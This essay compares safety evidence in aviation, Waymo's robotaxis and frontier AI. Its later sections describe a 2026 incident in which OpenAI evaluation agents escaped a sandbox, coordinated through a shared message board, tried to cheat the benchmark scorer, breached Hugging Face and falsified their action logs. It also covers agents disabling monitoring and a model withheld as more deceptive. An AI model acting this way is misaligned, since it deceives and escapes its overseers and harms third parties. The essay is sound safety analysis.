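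In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the panel were empty. Early reports pointed to missing bolts, which investigators later confirmed. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found this more ominous than an obscure design flaw would have been. He describes the pursuit of extreme reliability as a "march of nines," in which each step, say from 99.99% to 99.999%, forces engineers to deal with events ten times rarer. On this view, manufacturers should have learned to install bolts reliably before they began.

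He takes the lapse as a sign that Boeing had become less willing to make expensive decisions whose benefits appear only decades later. Regulators can't fully compel such decisions. For example, they can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification," but they can't define the difference precisely, so much depends on the manufacturer's judgment.

This explanation resembles the compliance defense that Downer rejects for Fukushima, since it blames a company for abandoning good practice and leaves the reputation of older airliners intact. He is more justified in using it for aviation, because airliners fly so much that an analyst could test it by comparing failure rates before and after the supposed decline. He warns against drawing large conclusions from so few cases.

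### What 271 million miles can settle

Downer's conditions are also useful for judging driverless cars, although this application is not his. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June. It estimated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for the human drivers and 185 for Waymo, a gap too large for luck to explain.

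A poor comparison might explain some of Waymo's advantage. People don't report every minor crash, and a taxi on city streets faces different hazards from a commuter on a freeway, so the human figure depends on how analysts adjust for these differences. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, finds the results promising but says the method calls for some caution. Still, a poor comparison could explain the whole advantage only if the analysts had overstated human drivers' injury crashes more than fivefold.

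The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentage, and on whether it holds in every city, than on whether Waymo has fewer crashes overall.

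The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the recent US average, human drivers would have had about 3.25 deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were just as deadly, the chance of no deaths would be e<sup>-3.25</sup>, or 4%, and the chance of at most one would be 16%. A single death could therefore turn fairly good evidence of an improvement into weak evidence. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within about 20% would take about 8 billion miles, thirty times as many as Waymo had driven. The national average also includes rural highways, so it is only a rough standard for a city taxi service.

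Even so, cars are far easier to check than airliners. If cars average 30 miles per hour, human driving results in one death about every 2.8 million hours, while the FAA allows a critical system one failure in a billion hours.

Miles driven are less informative about mistakes that many cars make together. Human drivers mostly err separately, but Waymo's cars run closely related software and could all misread the same rare emergency, much as one flood could stop both pumps in the basement. Their average safety record would look excellent until that emergency happened.

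### When the software changes

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, and its fleet now runs both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Restarting the count after every update would discard most of the evidence, but never restarting it would repeat the mistake made with the MAX, where a small addition to a proven airplane introduced a deadly fault.

A sensible compromise depends on how quickly new miles would reveal a bad update. Waymo's figures imply about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, we would expect about 27 injury crashes in 20 million miles instead of 14, a large enough difference to notice. A fleet of 4,500 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in about six weeks. An update that doubled only the risk of death could go unnoticed for hundreds of millions of miles.

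Frequent updates are thus compatible with design stability if each one changes little and the cars drive enough miles before the next. They can also speed up learning, because engineers can send a correction to every car at once. That doesn't ensure the correction works, and Waymo's troubles on freeways are a good test of whether it does.

### The same mistake after the fix

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). A spokesperson told ABC7 Los Angeles that the company had "identified an area of improvement" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Waymo paused freeway service and prepared a software update (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

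The problem recurred after freeway service resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety." The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second halt of the year, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

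Days later Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says cover all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed them by hand, and Waymo had already installed a fix. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for that problem by November 30, so it kept the cars off freeways. It said the problem arose in "unusual circumstances," according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That sounds a little like "beyond design basis," and it is no more convincing, because roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving.

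Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Such incidents don't appear in a count of injury crashes, so the 82% figure and the state's ban can both be justified. A car may enter work zones many times without hitting anyone before it kills a worker. California acted on close calls, which aviation investigators also study so that they can learn sooner and before anyone dies.

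A claim that a problem was "found and fixed" carries more weight when later miles can test the fix, but only if the fix passes. Waymo's June repair failed within five months in the most important sense, because the hazard was still there. The repair may have reduced incidents per freeway mile, but that can't be judged from incident counts alone.

Waymo's next repair will be easier to test than anything in the nuclear industry. Its cars had eleven incidents in 40 days, or about one every three and a half days. If Waymo returned to the same amount of freeway driving with a fix that did nothing, the chance of eleven days without an incident would be about 5%. Showing with similar confidence that a fix had cut the rate by nine-tenths would take about 110 days without an incident. Regulators should wait longer than that, because incidents can cluster. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles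 from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered one construction closure on November 5. Regulators could still have an answer within a year, whereas a nuclear operator who builds a higher sea wall may wait centuries for the flood that tests it. Developers of frontier AI models have no record comparable to Waymo's.

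## Frontier AI models: the July 2026 breach and how it was explained

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, replace them every few months and rely mostly on tests before release to assess their safety. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, such as breaking into a computer network. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions and reports honestly on its work. The developer compares the results with risk thresholds, levels at which it has promised stronger safeguards or a delay. It usually publishes the results in a long document called a system card. Some developers also write safety cases, which argue from evidence that a particular use of a model is safe enough.

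These documents seldom contain a figure like one accident per 100,000 years. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) explains that this is because nobody has accident statistics for such systems or a well-defined list of the ways they fail, and the systems keep changing. Navaie therefore treats aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as an analogy, and asks only for stronger evidence where the possible harm is worse. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited. Downer makes much the same point about bird tests.

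Leaving the number out is more honest than inventing one, but it makes an assessment harder to contradict. The record of reactor accidents can be evidence against a stated accident rate, whereas no number of incidents strictly contradicts a rating of "low risk." A critic can only question whether the reasons for the rating still seem sound.

Those reasons may also be getting harder to judge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. A developer under time pressure, with AI writing more of the text, can now produce a coherent document that nobody fully understands.

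### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The models ran as agents, using software tools and working through long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

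The sandbox did neither. The fullest outside account is the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found one another through a software service they shared and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

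The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Many had tasks that OpenAI didn't know were unsolvable. They soon worked out how to generate the answers anyway, but they expected an automatic scorer to check their methods, so they looked for clues about it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check methods, so the attack didn't help them on the test. They did reach five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

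OpenAI had treated each run as a separate trial, much as the analysts of the two pumps treated each pump. METR counted 533 agents that were on the message board well before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. If, for example, one in 100 agents working alone would join an attack, about five out of 533 would join. The comparison isn't fair, because agents that used the board were probably more willing to cheat than the rest, but the messages clearly mattered. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorization, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO."

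Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized that OpenAI had seen signs of the weakness for weeks. In May, an internal team noticed that agents in training had begun leaving one another notes and had found a way onto the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's own technical account, the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The shared service crashed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. The repair had lasted about a day, compared with a few months for Waymo's repair for construction zones.

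### A rare combination of common things

Downer does not appear to have applied his four defenses to frontier AI, but they fit much of what people said about the breach. The clearest match is the relevance defense. In its technical report, OpenAI described "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events," namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It added that the test settings did not reflect those of its products. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) had also stressed that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it never meant to release.

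OpenAI has some evidence for this defense. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was almost fifty times as likely to come up as any other. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100.

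Some failures are specific to a test setup, and this one partly was. But a hundredfold reduction doesn't guarantee a low rate. If one agent in 100 attacked infrastructure in the test, one in 10,000 would still do so in the product, or 100 in a million runs, unless other safeguards stopped them. ChatGPT's safeguards also didn't protect Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part in the attack.

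The "rare confluence" explanation is harder to accept. More than a fifth of the benchmark consisted of tasks no OpenAI model had solved, the company values persistence in models, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Perrow's argument about coinciding faults at Three Mile Island also applies here.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was not an isolated incident, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These are allegations, and many of the 80 incidents may have been minor. But judging how unusual the July events were requires details of every incident, which the state says OpenAI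 has refused to provide.

OpenAI's response to the lawsuit is in tension with its talk of an outlier. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two statements can both be true, because a common problem can have a rare and spectacular result. But if the problem is common, the breach is also evidence about other tests, at OpenAI and elsewhere.

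### Unknown flaws and known warnings

OpenAI also used a mild form of the interpretive defense. It wrote that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws. This resembles the argument that a flood exceeded the design basis, and Downer's reply to that argument applies here too. ExploitGym measures how well models attack software, so the sandbox had to withstand a capable attacker inside it, including one that could find new flaws. Agents had already found a new flaw in the same service in June.

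In its first announcement, OpenAI also took the break-in as a sign that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. That is correct, and it means that the capability evaluations were broadly right, while the assessment of the sandbox was wrong. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred." It never claimed that the sandbox had done its job, whereas Sir David King did claim this about the reactors at Fukushima.

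OpenAI blamed the procedures it used to pass on warnings rather than the individuals who let the June run continue, so it didn't use the compliance defense. Its critics came closer to using it. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which leaves open the possibility that the same tests would be safe if run more carefully. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise draws mostly old lessons from the breach, such as isolating whatever executes code.

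The agents also broke rules, and METR found that they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignments. An assessor can't dismiss this as human error, because an alignment evaluation is partly meant to establish whether a model follows its instructions.

Researchers had applied accident studies to AI before the details of the breach came out. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that disasters such as Challenger and Fukushima happened after organizations failed to act on known hazards, and so were not freak events. They also argue that a benchmark score describes one component, while accidents arise from how components, people and incentives interact.

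The July breach supports Kroll and colleagues on both points. Scoring the models would not have revealed that supposedly isolated agents shared a software service, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May. Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss talk of risk "from AI" itself, since the models' tendency to cheat was one of the causes. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident explains less of the breach, mainly the software flaws.

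### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI relied most on the redemption defense, and it gave up more in the short term than the NRC required of the reactor builders in Georgia after Fukushima. It called the breach a "warning shot" and paused some training. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed that the breach was a warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

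Some of the new rules address specific mistakes. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule might well have stopped the run that staff allowed to continue on June 27.

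OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But during its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is poor evidence of how it would handle a different one.

The monitoring can also fail. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI recommends several independent controls against each danger, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. This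 is good advice if the controls are in fact independent, an assumption the designers of the two pumps also made.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Researchers can often rerun an AI model under different conditions to find out why it failed, but nobody can repeat a reactor accident as an experiment. METR also wants investigators to remove parts of a model's training data to see how its behavior changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With that access, investigators could learn more from one AI failure than engineers usually learn from one nuclear accident.

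METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the breach, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction may therefore come from a different model, which the company does not name in its August summary.

The records weren't fully reliable either. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and in at least 96 of them agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsifications METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. It had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

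Even so, OpenAI was unusually open. Navaie looked for independent verification in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none. OpenAI let outside investigators in during its own inquiry, invited them back twice and gave them more data when they said the first set was incomplete. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

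The terms of the investigation limited what it could settle. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information. Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine whether the breach belonged to a broader pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate. They did examine whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior, a question added at OpenAI's request. They could therefore look for evidence that the test was peculiar, but not for similar incidents that would count against calling the breach an outlier. A commenter on LessWrong, where METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, asked for "NTSB-level access," the kind American investigators have after a plane crash.

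### The model OpenAI did not release

By the end of July, OpenAI had shut down the main model behind the breach. A developer can reasonably argue that an old model's failure is limited evidence about its replacement. But by the same reasoning, the old model's successes are limited evidence too, so a developer that replaces its models quickly has less evidence that the new ones are safe.

A new model may also be worse than the one it replaces. In September, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported what it had done. The July agents had failed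 in similar ways.

Here an assessment stopped a release, and OpenAI accepted the result instead of explaining it away. The assessment compared the model with its predecessor, as the FAA does with airliners, which doesn't require an accident probability. But the FAA can draw on decades of flights by the older airplane, and OpenAI had nothing similar. Catching one bad model also doesn't show how many other bad models would pass. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one making it.

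A pass is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested. Navaie warns that an advanced model may mask unsafe behavior during an evaluation, so an apparent pass may itself be a sign of deception. The July agents were already trying to influence how they were graded. At least a fifth of those whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record, although in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

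An AI model, unlike a jet engine, may be able to detect that it is being tested, which can make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that a safe model passes an evaluation 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely should be 91% confident that the model is safe after it passes. If the unsafe model can detect the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass should leave her only 52% confident.
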